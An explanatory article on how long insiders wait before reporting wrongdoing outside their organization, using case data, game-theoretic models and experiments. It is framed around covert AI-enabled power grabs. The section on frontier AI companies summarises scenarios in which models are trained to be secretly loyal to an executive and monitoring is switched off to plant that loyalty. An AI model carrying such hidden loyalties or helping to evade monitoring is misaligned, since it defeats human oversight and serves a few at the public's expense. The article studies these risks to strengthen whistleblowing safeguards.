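# How long insiders wait before reporting wrongdoing outside their organization

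## The stages between noticing wrongdoing and reporting it outside

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organization who discloses wrongdoing there to someone who may be able to act on it. An internal report goes to a manager, a compliance office, the board, or a hotline that the organization or a contractor runs to take such reports, often anonymously. An external report goes to anyone outside the organization, such as a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator or a journalist. Many people report internally first and then wait weeks, months or years before reporting externally, and the wrongdoing tends to continue in the meantime. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew its cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of them.

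Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees that someone has switched off the activity logs for a training run, the long computation that produces a model. People outside the company could hear of it the next day, two years later, or never. The timing depends on several different delays, and a measure that shortens one of them may not shorten the others.

### Five stages

| Stage | Begins with | Ends with |
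|---|---|---|
| Detection | the wrongful act | the first sign that a witness notices |
| Judgment | that first sign | the witness's conviction that something is wrong |
| Hesitation | that conviction | the first internal report |
| Escalation | the first internal report | the first external report |
| Response | the first external report | action by whoever received it |

Suppose an engineer notices on a Monday that logs have been turned off. This ends the detection stage, though the logs may have been off for a month. How long detection takes depends on how well the wrongdoers hide the act and on who happens to look. In the next stage, judgment, the engineer tries to work out whether anything is wrong. A colleague has heard that the security team is running a confidential inquiry into leaks, which could well be true and would explain the logs. By the second Friday, the engineer no longer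 believes this explanation. People usually have the next stage, hesitation, in mind when they ask why nobody spoke up. The engineer now knows enough to raise the matter but puts off the conversation until after a product launch.

Escalation starts once a manager has promised to look into the matter. Waiting for the result is reasonable but slow. The median internal case in 2025 took 28 days to close, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 4,052 organizations.

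Witnesses have little control over the response to their report. Law enforcement and regulatory agencies rely on tips from workers, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Workers who send tips risk retaliation, which ranges from exclusion and demotion to dismissal, lawsuits and threats. A tip may also wait to be reviewed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort them, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per employee.

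Not everyone goes through the stages in this order. In Beri and Baker's sample, 15 of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report outside the organization, so they spent no time escalating from an internal report. The other 15 first reported internally. By their last report, at least 83% of the 30 had gone outside.

The reporting delay is the time from when an insider first notices wrongdoing to when they first report it outside the organization. It includes the judgment, hesitation and escalation stages. It excludes detection and response, although either can determine whether exposure comes in time to matter.

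Few researchers measure the time between noticing wrongdoing and reporting it outside. Beri and Baker measure from the whistleblower's discovery of the wrongdoing to the first report to anybody, inside or outside the organization. At least 67% reported within a year, and the mean for the 25 cases with usable dates was also under a year. Half of those first reports went to someone in the organization, so in many of the cases it must have taken longer for an outsider to hear. NAVEX measures from the alleged incident to the internal report, so its figures include the time before the wrongdoing was noticed but not the time between reporting inside and reporting outside. Its result for 2025 is 8 days using each organization's median, or 24 days using each organization's mean. Because the two sources measure different intervals, their results don't show that NAVEX's hotline users report faster.

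### How to read a delay figure

Even with an agreed start and end, a single number can mislead badly. Suppose ten people notice wrongdoing at work. Six report it outside the organization, after 5, 15, 30, 50, 200 and 900 days, and four never do.

| What a researcher might calculate | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean delay of the six who reported | 200 days |
| Median delay of the six who reported | 40 days |
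| Mean delay if the study ends after one year | 60 days |
| Mean delay in a list of famous cases (the 200-day and 900-day reporters) | 550 days |
| Day by which half of all ten had reported | day 200 |
| Share of all ten who reported within 30 days | 3 in 10 |

All of these figures are correct for the same ten people, but the averages leave out the four silent witnesses because they have no delay to enter. A reader who sees "median delay: 40 days" may well assume that a typical witness goes outside within six weeks, though seven of the ten have said nothing to outsiders by day 40. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest witness waited. If that delay had been twenty years instead of 900 days, the median would still be 40 days, while the mean would rise to almost 1,270. In a study that ends after a year, the 900-day reporter is indistinguishable from the people who never report.

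The row for famous cases rests on a guess that newspapers take up the affairs that had time to grow large. The bias could run the other way if editors prefer a dramatic resignation in the first week. Either would be a selection effect, a distortion caused by a dataset holding only some of the cases. Beri and Baker acknowledge one in their own data. They sampled at random, but from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower support group, so every case is well known and every whistleblower in the sample got a report through. Cases where everyone kept quiet are missing. Their figures therefore measure how long well-known whistleblowers took before a first report, but can't be used to estimate the chance that a person who notices something will report it within a month.

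Real data also have this long tail. In the 19 cases from the same sample where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it lasted a median of 3 years and a mean of about 7. Two cases, which lasted 26 and 38 years, account for much of the difference.

For most purposes, the useful figure is the share of all witnesses who have reported by a given day (the last row of the table). It is also the hardest to get, because someone has to find and count the witnesses who have not reported.

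If the ten had all seen the same wrongdoing, outsiders would have heard about it on day 5, when the first of them reported it. Because the speed of a disclosure depends on the quickest witness, the number of witnesses matters a great deal. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of going outside within some period, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, roughly the share of the invented ten who had gone outside after two weeks, the chance of disclosure is 65% with ten witnesses and 27% with three. The true chance is lower if witnesses hold back together, as colleagues are likely to do when they share a manager or have all heard the same innocent explanation.

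### Why the question arises for frontier AI companies

The number of witnesses is central to one worry about frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, notes that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse an order, and officials can resign or talk. AI systems that outperform the best human experts could do their work, and whoever controlled the systems would no longer need the consent of soldiers or officials.

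The paper describes three developments that would make a coup easier. Leaders could openly have AI systems trained to obey them personally. They could keep the strongest capabilities, for instance in hacking or weapons design, to themselves. Or they could build secret loyalties into models, so that a system appears to serve its users and the law while it works for one person. In the corporate version of the third, a chief executive first replaces engineers with AI systems that follow the executive's orders. Those systems train the next generation to be secretly loyal, each generation does the same to the next, and eventually their successors run military equipment.

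Here, a covert power grab is a secret attempt by a few insiders to use advanced AI to take control they have no legitimate claim to. *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes paths that are public. For example, if a president publicly demands that military robots obey presidential orders, a whistleblower has little to reveal.

Davidson and colleagues say the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. They judged that it would have been very difficult at that time to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to try. In a later interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up".

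The report's figures on speed describe research rather than plots. An AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would get through a month of human thinking in a day. The report cites an estimate by Davidson of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. It also predicts that a single project could, within months, put more intellectual labour into military research than the rest of the world manages in a decade. These figures suggest that a plot might move quickly once it is under way, but they don't show how many days would separate the first suspicious sign from the point of no return.

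Davidson and colleagues count corporate whistleblowers among the existing checks on leaders, and they recommend secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a failsafe. They also want several people to review all the code that goes into a model, and different teams to control different steps of its development, which would increase the number of potential witnesses. Yet the scenarios they describe depend on removing those witnesses. AI systems could develop weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow", and if a chief executive demanded unmonitored access to the strongest models, employees would struggle to prevent it even if they wanted to.

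Davidson was more hopeful in the interview about plots that need many people. If a company told its whole staff to keep quiet about a coup, the instruction would "backfire". A small group would still have to worry that employees might test the model themselves, or that someone might look through its training data records. Davidson also imagined a new testing method that exposes the model's loyalty five years later, if a copy of the model still exists. In that case, nearly all the delay would be time taken to detect the loyalty, which more courage among the staff would not have shortened.

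AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional timeline that builds on the Forethought report. In July 2027, the chief executive starts to discuss the plan with an unmonitored AI assistant. In August, the executive gives the order and asks a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams for the missing access, on the pretext of a confidential investigation into insider threats. Monitoring is turned off, and the loyalty is in place before the next model starts work. Open dominance takes until late 2028 or later. According to the story, a larger conspiracy would leave "fewer potential whistleblowers", though powerful AI may make human allies unnecessary. The people best placed to notice anything in August are the few who granted the access, but they already have an explanation for it, so they are stuck at the judgment stage, much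 like the engineer with the missing logs.

The window is the time between the first sign an insider could notice and the moment when exposure would no longer stop the plan. A disclosure can succeed only if the time before somebody notices the sign, the reporting delay, and the response all fit inside the window. In the AI Futures Project's story, the window is a few weeks if one accepts the Project's view that the executive holds "an essentially winning position" by the end of August. It is more than a year if a credible disclosure in 2028 could still have kept the model out of the armed forces. The story cannot settle which of these is nearer the truth, because it is an illustration with assumptions chosen to let the plan succeed.

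"Days or weeks" is therefore an assumption to test, and a deliberately strict one. Staff who could report a plot outside the organization that quickly could also do it with more time. If they could not, the importance of that failure would depend on whether a real plot would leave them so little time.

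## Theories of why people who know wait

An engineer who has known for three weeks that activity logs are missing, and has told nobody outside the organization, may still lack evidence, may be giving managers time to answer, or may hope that a colleague will go first. Theorists have modelled all of these reasons, mostly one at a time. In all the models, people report sooner when they have less to lose by reporting, but the models differ on whether ten witnesses would report sooner than two.

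### Deciding to report, and trying inside first

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) describes whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. The observer decides whether an activity is illegal, immoral or illegitimate, and then whether to report it. The organization decides whether to stop the activity, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. The observer's two decisions correspond to the judgment and hesitation stages, and the organization's two take up much of the escalation stage. The model has no separate decision about whether the observer is the right person to report, though auditors and ombudsmen may have an official duty to report.

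Clear evidence makes the first decision easier. The second depends on how serious the wrongdoing is, whether the observer knows where to complain, what a complaint would achieve and what the observer might lose by complaining. Near and Miceli suspect that observers consider effectiveness first, because someone who expects a report to change nothing has no reason to think about retaliation. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% put effectiveness among their two most important motives, while about 40% chose protection from retaliation.

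How much an employee stands to lose by reporting depends on how much the employee and the organization need each other. An employee with other job prospects or a supportive family has less to lose. An organization that can't easily replace the employee has less freedom to retaliate. That protection would weaken in the scenarios Davidson and colleagues describe, where AI systems take over engineers' work.

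The four decisions can repeat. Someone complains to an ombudsman, gets no suitable response, and starts again with a regulator or a newspaper. If the organization retaliates, the person may complain about that too. Near and Miceli call time an important variable in this process but give no figures for it.

Near and Miceli draw on the economist Albert Hirschman to explain why so many people report inside first. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two responses to an organization in decline: leaving it (exit) and complaining in the hope of improving it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Whistleblowing is a form of voice, and a loyal employee may well assume that top managers don't know about the wrongdoing and would want to know. Near and Miceli cite case studies in which the great majority of corporate whistleblowers considered themselves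 very loyal. They complained inside and went outside only after being rebuffed and punished.

Loyalty could therefore lead people to report sooner inside their organization but later outside it. It may also keep them from reporting at all. *Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing* (1994), a survey of management accountants, found that the intention to report was strongest among those moderately committed to their organization and weaker among those with very low or very high commitment. The survey measured only stated intentions, but experiments have also tested how loyalty affects behaviour.

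### Waiting for evidence

Suppose a false report would do harm *F*, in damaged careers and a wasted investigation, and silence about real wrongdoing would do harm *S*. If the probability of wrongdoing is *P*, the expected harm is (1 − *P*)*F* from reporting and *PS* from silence. Reporting is the better choice once *P* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *S*), which is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 80% if a false report is four times as bad as silence.

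Suppose the engineer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance of a plot, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each new clue is three times as likely if there is a plot as if there is an innocent explanation, so each one triples the odds.

| Clues so far | Odds of wrongdoing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |

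The engineer needs three clues to reach a threshold of 50% and four to reach 80%. At one clue a week, the more cautious engineer reports after four weeks instead of three.

A large difference in caution adds only a week to the wait here. The strength of the clues matters more. If each clue multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the engineer would need 8 weeks to pass the lower threshold and 11 to pass the higher one. A single document that multiplied the odds by 100 would raise the probability from 5% to 84% in a day. A cover story would lengthen the wait. If the rumour of a leak inquiry cut the odds to a third, it would cancel one clue and add a week.

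Some survey evidence fits this account. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations. People who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if the evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing serious. This result concerns whether people reported, though, and a threshold could affect that without much affecting how long they waited.

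The threshold also gives insiders a reason, apart from loyalty, to report internally first. A mistaken question to a manager does less damage than a mistaken accusation in a newspaper, so it requires less certainty. An engineer who must be 50% sure to approach the manager and 80% sure to approach a journalist would speak to the manager in week three and the journalist in week four, even if the manager never replied.

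The calculation so far assumes that a true report does the witness no harm. If it brings retaliation that the witness counts as a harm of size *R*, the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *S* − *R*). Where *F* and *S* are equal and *R* is three-quarters as large, the threshold rises from 50% to 80%. Once *R* is as large as *S*, even certainty about the wrongdoing is not enough to make the witness report it. Doubts about whether anyone would act on the report also raise the threshold, because they reduce the harm the witness expects to prevent.

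The rule compares reporting now with never reporting, but a witness can usually wait another week. Waiting makes sense even after the threshold is passed if the next clue will probably resolve the witness's doubt and a week's delay does little harm. When the chance to report is about to end, waiting no longer has this advantage and the rule applies.

### Waiting for somebody else

Once several people are convinced, each may prefer that someone else in the group report and suffer the consequences. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that *N* people know about the wrongdoing and that a report from any one of them is enough. The person who reports suffers a loss *c*. Until somebody reports, each of them loses *d* per day, perhaps through guilt or harm from the wrongdoing.

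In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone follows the same plan and nobody can gain by departing from it. They can't all plan to report on the same day, because each would then do better by leaving it to the others. Instead, each person reports at random, at some rate λ per day, and must be indifferent between reporting now and holding on a little longer. Holding on for a short time *t* costs *dt*. It saves *c* if one of the other *N* − 1 people reports in that time, which has a probability of about (*N* − 1)λ*t*. Indifference requires

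*dt* = (*N* − 1)λ*t* × *c*, so λ = *d*/((*N* − 1)*c*).

The group as a whole reports at the rate *N*λ. The expected wait is one divided by that rate, or (*N* − 1)*c*/(*Nd*).

If reporting is as bad for a person as 60 days of delay (*c*/*d* = 60), a group of two takes 30 days on average to report and a group of ten takes 54. A lone witness has nobody to wait for and reports at once. Each person in the group of ten plans to wait 540 days on average, but the group takes only 54 because the first report ends the wait for everyone. Nobody gains from waiting, since each person's expected loss is *c*, the same as if they had reported on the first day.

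In the volunteer's dilemma, each witness becomes less likely to report outside the organization as the group grows, and the drop is large enough that the chance of anyone reporting also falls. If each witness's chance of reporting were fixed, extra witnesses would make a report more likely.

This result depends on everyone facing the same cost. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, modelled a group whose members each know their own cost of acting but not the others'. People with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost acts first. If delay costs a constant *d* per day, the expected wait has the same form as before, except that the expected lowest cost in the group replaces *c*. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 120 days' worth of delay, so the average is still 60.

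| Witnesses | Expected wait, everyone's cost is 60 days | Chance of a report within two weeks, everyone's cost is 60 days | Expected wait, costs from 0 to 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 days | 37% | 20 days |
| 5 | 48 days | 25% | 16 days |
| 10 | 54 days | 23% | 10 days |
| 50 | 59 days | 21% | 2 days |

Any given person still waits longer in a larger group. Someone who minds reporting as much as 30 days of delay would wait about 5 days with one colleague and 41 with nine. The larger group reports sooner because it probably includes somebody who minds reporting much less. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg found a similar pattern in a model of competing groups, where members who are equally averse to acting are more reluctant to act in a larger group, but the conflict may still end earlier.

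This advantage disappears if a plotter can choose the witnesses. If the plotter lets in only people whose costs are between 60 and 120 days, ten of them would take an average of 59 days to report, instead of 10. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story does something similar by asking a few compliant employees for access.

Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that waiting games with private information generally also have a continuum of asymmetric equilibria. In these, people may behave very differently even if the only visible difference between them doesn't affect what they stand to gain or lose. If everyone expects the head of security to speak up, including the head of security, there may be no delay, but the delay could be long if the head of security doesn't share that expectation. An explicit duty to report might therefore help by settling who should go first, even if it didn't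 reduce what that person stood to lose by reporting.

### Waiting for a second report

One report is not always enough for the authorities to bring charges. When Jerry Sandusky, an American football coach, was first accused of child abuse in 2008, the state attorney general told the accuser that the authorities needed more victims before they could charge him. Police arrested him only after a second report in 2010. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) uses the case to introduce a model of accusations made without hard evidence.

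Lee and Suen's model has two periods, with at most one victim in each. A victim knows her own cost of reporting but not whether there is another victim. Innocent people can face false accusers, who have the same costs and rewards as true victims. In the equilibrium they focus on, the authorities act only if they receive two reports. Victims with low costs report at once, and the rest wait and report if somebody else does.

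A victim who waits avoids the burden of a report that might go nowhere, but one who goes first can encourage an earlier or later victim to come forward. Lee and Suen prove that this encouragement effect is stronger, so the more likely it is that another victim exists, the more reason a victim has to report at once. Because sexual offenders often repeat their crimes, true victims have better grounds than false accusers to expect support from another victim, and more of them report promptly.

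In the paper's worked example, a true victim has a 60% chance of having a counterpart and a false accuser has a 20% chance. The paper puts the share of true victims who hold back at first at 59%, although its equation gives 55%. Among false accusers, 83% hold back. Two prompt reports then multiply the odds of guilt more than sevenfold, but a prompt report followed by a delayed one multiplies them only about fivefold, so someone who waited for good reasons loses credibility.

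The presence of others who could report has the opposite effect when a single report is enough. The following shares of victims who report at once come from solving Lee and Suen's equations, assuming victims care as much about later costs and benefits as about immediate ones.

| Chance that another victim exists | Two reports needed | One report enough |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 80% |
| 60% | 45% | 40% |

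When one report is enough, nobody needs encouragement to follow, and only the temptation to leave the job to someone else remains.

An extension of the model also accounts for first reports that arrive late. If victims give less weight to harms that come later, some put off reporting but are still the first to report. In one example, 20% of first-period victims would report at once, and another 6% would wait one period before reporting first. The remaining 74% would report only after someone else had.

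Employees who see signs of a plot are in a similar position if none of them has proof or knows who else has noticed, but they may have less reason to expect support. Lee and Suen contrast their model with one in which the offender limits the number of victims to avoid multiple accusations. True victims then expect little corroboration, and accusations become less informative. A careful plotter would have the same reason to limit the number of witnesses.

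### Holding a report until others match it

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed a way to remove the risk of being the first to accuse someone. A trusted intermediary holds each accusation and forwards it only when a set number of people have accused the same person. Some services for AI company staff use a version of this idea. Depositors don't know whether they are first, but they know the intermediary won't forward their accusation alone. Being matched with other accusers also helps people who are unsure whether what they saw was wrong, because it shows that somebody else found it worth reporting.

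Ayres and Unkovic simulated how an escrow would affect sexual harassment complaints at a university, using inputs from informal conversations with professors and students. Without an escrow, 10% of victims complain openly. With one, 15% of those who would have stayed silent make a deposit, but 5% of those who would have complained openly also make a deposit instead. The intermediary forwards complaints once there are two against the same professor. The chance that a harassing professor faces an investigation rises from 27.3% to 31.2%, and about 74% of deposits are never matched. If the intermediary waits for three complaints, 97% of deposits go unmatched and investigations become slightly rarer than with no escrow. An escrow also does slight harm if most victims would have complained openly anyway.

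If colleagues witness the same act and decide independently whether to report it, the two-complaint escrow raises the chance of disclosure from 27% to 31% with three witnesses, and from 65% to 81% with ten. With a single witness, it lowers the chance from 10% to 9.5%. An escrow therefore helps most when many people have noticed something and few would speak up alone.

An information escrow can also add to the delay, since a deposited complaint has no effect until a matching one arrives. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors change their minds and complain directly, an option that a witness with little time to report would need.

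Lee and Suen object for a different reason: making a deposit has almost no downside, so in their model false accusers do it as readily as true victims. A report therefore no longer gains credibility from its author's willingness to go first. In their worked example, two matched reports multiply the odds of guilt by only three. If the authorities need stronger evidence than that, they will ignore the matches and nobody will make a deposit. Ayres and Unkovic expect matched reports to be more credible, because people who can't see each other's accounts can't copy them. Much depends on what the reports contain. The accusations in Lee and Suen's model have no details to compare, but it would be hard to dismiss reports from two engineers who separately named the same training run and the same missing hours.

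### Where the models conflict and what they omit

The effect of extra witnesses depends largely on how good their evidence is. People with only a suspicion need one another, so knowing that others have noticed should make them quicker to speak. If they all hold the same conclusive document, any of them could report alone, and each can leave it to the rest. Better evidence could therefore help people judge what they have seen sooner but make them hesitate longer before reporting it, unless someone in the group has little to lose by speaking up.

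In the formal models, witnesses never talk to each other. If two engineers each found one clue a week and compared notes, each would have four clues after two weeks instead of two. They could also agree to report together, so that neither waits for the other to go first. The risk is that one of them confides in someone loyal to the plotters.

Lee and Suen also treat wrongdoers as mostly passive. They acknowledge leaving out settlements, confidentiality clauses and much of what an accused person might do in response. Wrongdoers who learned of an internal complaint could delete records or move the witness to another team, and the evidence might weaken over time rather than improve.

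The volunteer's dilemma also assumes that each day of delay does the same harm. In a covert power grab, a month's delay might do little damage as long as there is still time to stop it. Witnesses who knew the deadline might all wait until the last moment to report. Those who thought the deadline was later than it was would miss it without ever having decided to stay silent.

None of the models includes a time scale, so the 60 days in the volunteer examples is an assumption, and the wait changes in proportion to it. If reporting were as bad for a witness as 6 days of delay, the first report from ten identical witnesses would come after 5.4 days on average. If it were as bad as 600 days of delay, the average would be about a year and a half.

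## Experiments on reporting and its timing

An experiment could supply the time scale that the models lack, but most researchers ask participants whether they would report wrongdoing rather than when. In *Making Crime Pay*, a chapter of Baker's *Research on Professional Responsibility and Ethics in Accounting*, Scheetz and Wall (2019) instead asked people how soon they would tell a regulator about a fraud they had discovered.

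### A reward that may slow people down

The study concerns the Dodd–Frank Act, a 2010 US law that pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. This threshold could give employees a reason to wait, although one would expect a reward to make them hurry because somebody else might claim it first. For example, if an employee discovers a fraud of $600,000 that is still growing, a report today may earn nothing, while a report next year could earn a great deal.

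In the first of three stages, Scheetz and Wall presented office workers and managers with a fraud either above or below the $1 million mark and varied whether they were aware of the law. Awareness appeared to strengthen the intention to delay reporting, though Scheetz and Wall had predicted the opposite. Managers in particular seemed inclined to wait when the fraud was too small to earn an award. In the second stage, which used open-ended interviews, people were unsure whether the threshold applied to the size of the fraud or of the sanctions, even with the provision in front of them.

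The third stage was an experiment with accountants, who are more likely to know the law and to come across this kind of fraud. Scheetz and Wall clarified the reward rules for some of them. The accountants were more cautious than the first group and wanted to see whether an internal report worked before reporting outside the organization.

Sixteen people said they would never report, apparently because they feared losing their jobs or suffering other retaliation. An average of the intended delays would leave them out.

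These answers are all intentions, since nobody in the study had a real fraud to report or a real job to lose by reporting it. Scheetz and Wall cite one actual case that fits the pattern, brought under a law that rewards people who sue over fraud against the US government. The whistleblower first contacted lawyers in 1987, when the damages were $13.1 million, and filed the suit in 1990, when they were $41.5 million. The case settled in 1994 for $59.5 million. The whistleblower received 22.5% of the settlement, about $13.4 million, which was more than the entire damages in 1987. The reward may explain the three-year wait, but so may other causes, such as the time it takes to prepare a lawsuit.

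An engineer who suspects a power grab has no $1 million threshold to wait for, so the accountants' answer is probably more relevant. If the engineer also wants to see whether an internal report works, the delay depends on how long the company can keep the outcome of that report uncertain.

### What people predict and what they do

Intentions would be a reasonable substitute for behaviour if people were good at predicting what they would do. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange tested whether they are in a 2012 experiment with students at VU University in Amsterdam. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), a review of research designs, uses the experiment as its example of a staged situation in which researchers can watch people report or stay silent.

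An experimenter in formal dress asked each of 149 students for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a study of sensory deprivation in which earlier participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, and he had not let them. He now wanted to repeat the study with students, and asked the student to write a message persuading the named friends to take part. The message had to use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and could not mention the harmful effects. The experimenter left the student alone for three minutes to think, and then for seven minutes in a second room, which had a computer for writing the message, a mailbox, and forms for reporting the study anonymously to the university's research committee.

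The researchers described the same situation in detail to another 138 students and asked them what they would do and what the average student would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message and did not report | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused but did not report | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

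The share of students who predicted that they would report (64.5%) was almost seven times the share who did (9.4%). An error this large greatly changes estimates of the chance that a secret gets out. If three witnesses decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 96% when each has a 64.5% chance of reporting, but 26% when each has a 9.4% chance.

Part of the gap may come from how the choice looked to each group. The students who made predictions had read a description that laid out the options, while those in the laboratory had to notice the forms and realize they were meant for them. The experimenter observed that students who refused had usually made up their minds in the first room and then paid little attention to anything else. The researchers suspect that some didn't realize they could do more than refuse. An engineer at an AI company who declines to work on something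 suspicious, or resigns over it, might likewise feel that the matter is settled and not report it to anyone outside.

Nine of the 14 students who reported had also written the message. They complied in front of the experimenter but complained anonymously, so a manager who judged them by their cooperation would have thought they were loyal.

The 9.4% is the share who reported within about ten minutes. The researchers explained the deception before the students went home, so nobody had the chance to think it over and complain the next day. The committee also belonged to the students' own university, which makes these internal reports. People could be more or less likely to report externally after two weeks of reflection, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

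Other studies show a similar but weaker pattern. Fischer and Gollwitzer compared two studies of each type and found that over 60% of participants reported in written scenarios, where they lose nothing by reporting and look good for it, but fewer than 40% did in staged situations and games played for money. They chose the studies partly for convenience and acknowledge that the designs differ in other ways.

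Fischer and Gollwitzer also draw on a 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, which found that the factors that predict intentions to report don't necessarily predict actual reporting. The evidence was thin, as each link between a predictor and actual reporting rested on only two to six studies. Still, a policy could make people say they would report without making them do it, so one can't estimate actual reporting by simply scaling intentions down by a fixed factor.

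People also misjudge what would lead them to report wrongdoing. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by Dungan, Young and Waytz that linked actual reporting to concern for others and to loyalty. The 150 people they polled, from many professions, underestimated the influence of both and expected features of the organization to matter much more than they appeared to.

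### Loyalty to the wrongdoer

Loyalty to an organization can lead people to tell a manager before a regulator, while loyalty to the wrongdoer may keep them from telling anyone. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) treats the decision to report as a conflict between fairness, which requires equal treatment for everyone, and loyalty, which puts one's own group first. The paper covers any report of unethical behaviour to a third party, including reports about relatives, so most of its scenarios do not involve a shared workplace.

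They first asked 83 people recruited online to rate how much fairness and loyalty mattered to their moral judgments. The participants also chose whether a fair person or a loyal one was morally better, and which they would rather have as a friend. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. Those who leaned towards fairness were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, so this preference accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's willingness to report.

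In three more experiments, Waytz and colleagues tried to shift the preference by having participants write about the importance of either fairness or loyalty. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participants | What they rated | After writing about fairness | After writing about loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | Willingness to report the seven offences | 4.98 | 4.47 |
| 151 | The same, with the essay presented as a separate study | 4.67 | 4.30 |
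| 157 | Action against a careless online worker | 4.36 | 3.72 |

A few minutes of writing moved the averages by roughly half a point. Because everyone wrote one essay or the other, it is unclear whether praising fairness encouraged reporting or praising loyalty discouraged it. In the first of these experiments, the essays made a difference of 0.88 points when the offender was a relative but only 0.11 when the offender was a stranger. Members of a small team who have worked together for years may be more like friends than strangers to each other. If so, loyalty would have the most influence on the people best placed to see wrongdoing.

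The last experiment is closest to real behaviour. Participants saw a typing task that the previous worker had supposedly done badly, and said whether that worker had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. Fischer and Gollwitzer doubt that this counts as whistleblowing, because the offence was too mild and answering the questions was closer to punishing a peer than to disclosing wrongdoing. Participants also risked nothing by answering.

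Waytz and colleagues asked another 135 people to recall a time when they had reported somebody they knew, or had chosen not to. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who had reported rated fairness 7.98 and loyalty 4.72 on average as reasons for their decision. Those who had kept quiet rated fairness 4.51 and loyalty 7.55. The decisions were real, but people may remember the more flattering reason for them, such as loyalty rather than fear for keeping quiet.

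Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers choose between loyalties to different groups, as well as between loyalty and fairness, and that the decision depends on how abstractly they think about the situation. They suggest that reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to could remove some psychological barriers to reporting. In an AI company, employees who see themselves as members of a profession or citizens of a country might find it easier to report than those who think mainly of their team.

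### Money, judgment and retaliation

Rewards have a large effect in some experiments, but the effect depends on who is watching. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran a game with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some joined firms of one manager and two employees, and the others played members of the public. To build loyalty, the researchers first gave each firm joint tasks, such as telling paintings by Klee from paintings by Kandinsky. Everyone in the firm earned money if any one of them was right.

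The manager could then double a fund shared by the firm, either by solving at least eight of twelve hard multiplication problems or by "breaking the law". Breaking the law cost each of six members of the public the equivalent of $1. Reporting it cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, the employee received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. Butler and colleagues varied whether the public could respond to a whistleblower with a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and whether the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money.

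| Share of employees willing to report | No reward, no faces | Reward, no faces | No reward, faces | Reward and faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

The reward added 30 to 40 percentage points in three of the four comparisons. It made no difference when the public knew about its losses but couldn't respond, which Butler and colleagues had not expected and explain only tentatively. They also found no sign that the reward made public judgment less of an encouragement, though they had suspected it would because paid whistleblowers would expect to look greedy.

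When the public didn't know it was losing money, the prospect of being judged reduced employees' willingness to report by about 16 percentage points in an analysis of the pooled data. Neither of the separate comparisons (19% against 9% and 59% against 40%) is statistically significant, and each percentage is based on only about 26 employees. A covert power grab resembles this condition because outsiders don't yet know that they have anything to lose. The result gives some reason to think that insiders would be more willing to report such a plot if the public couldn't learn who they were.

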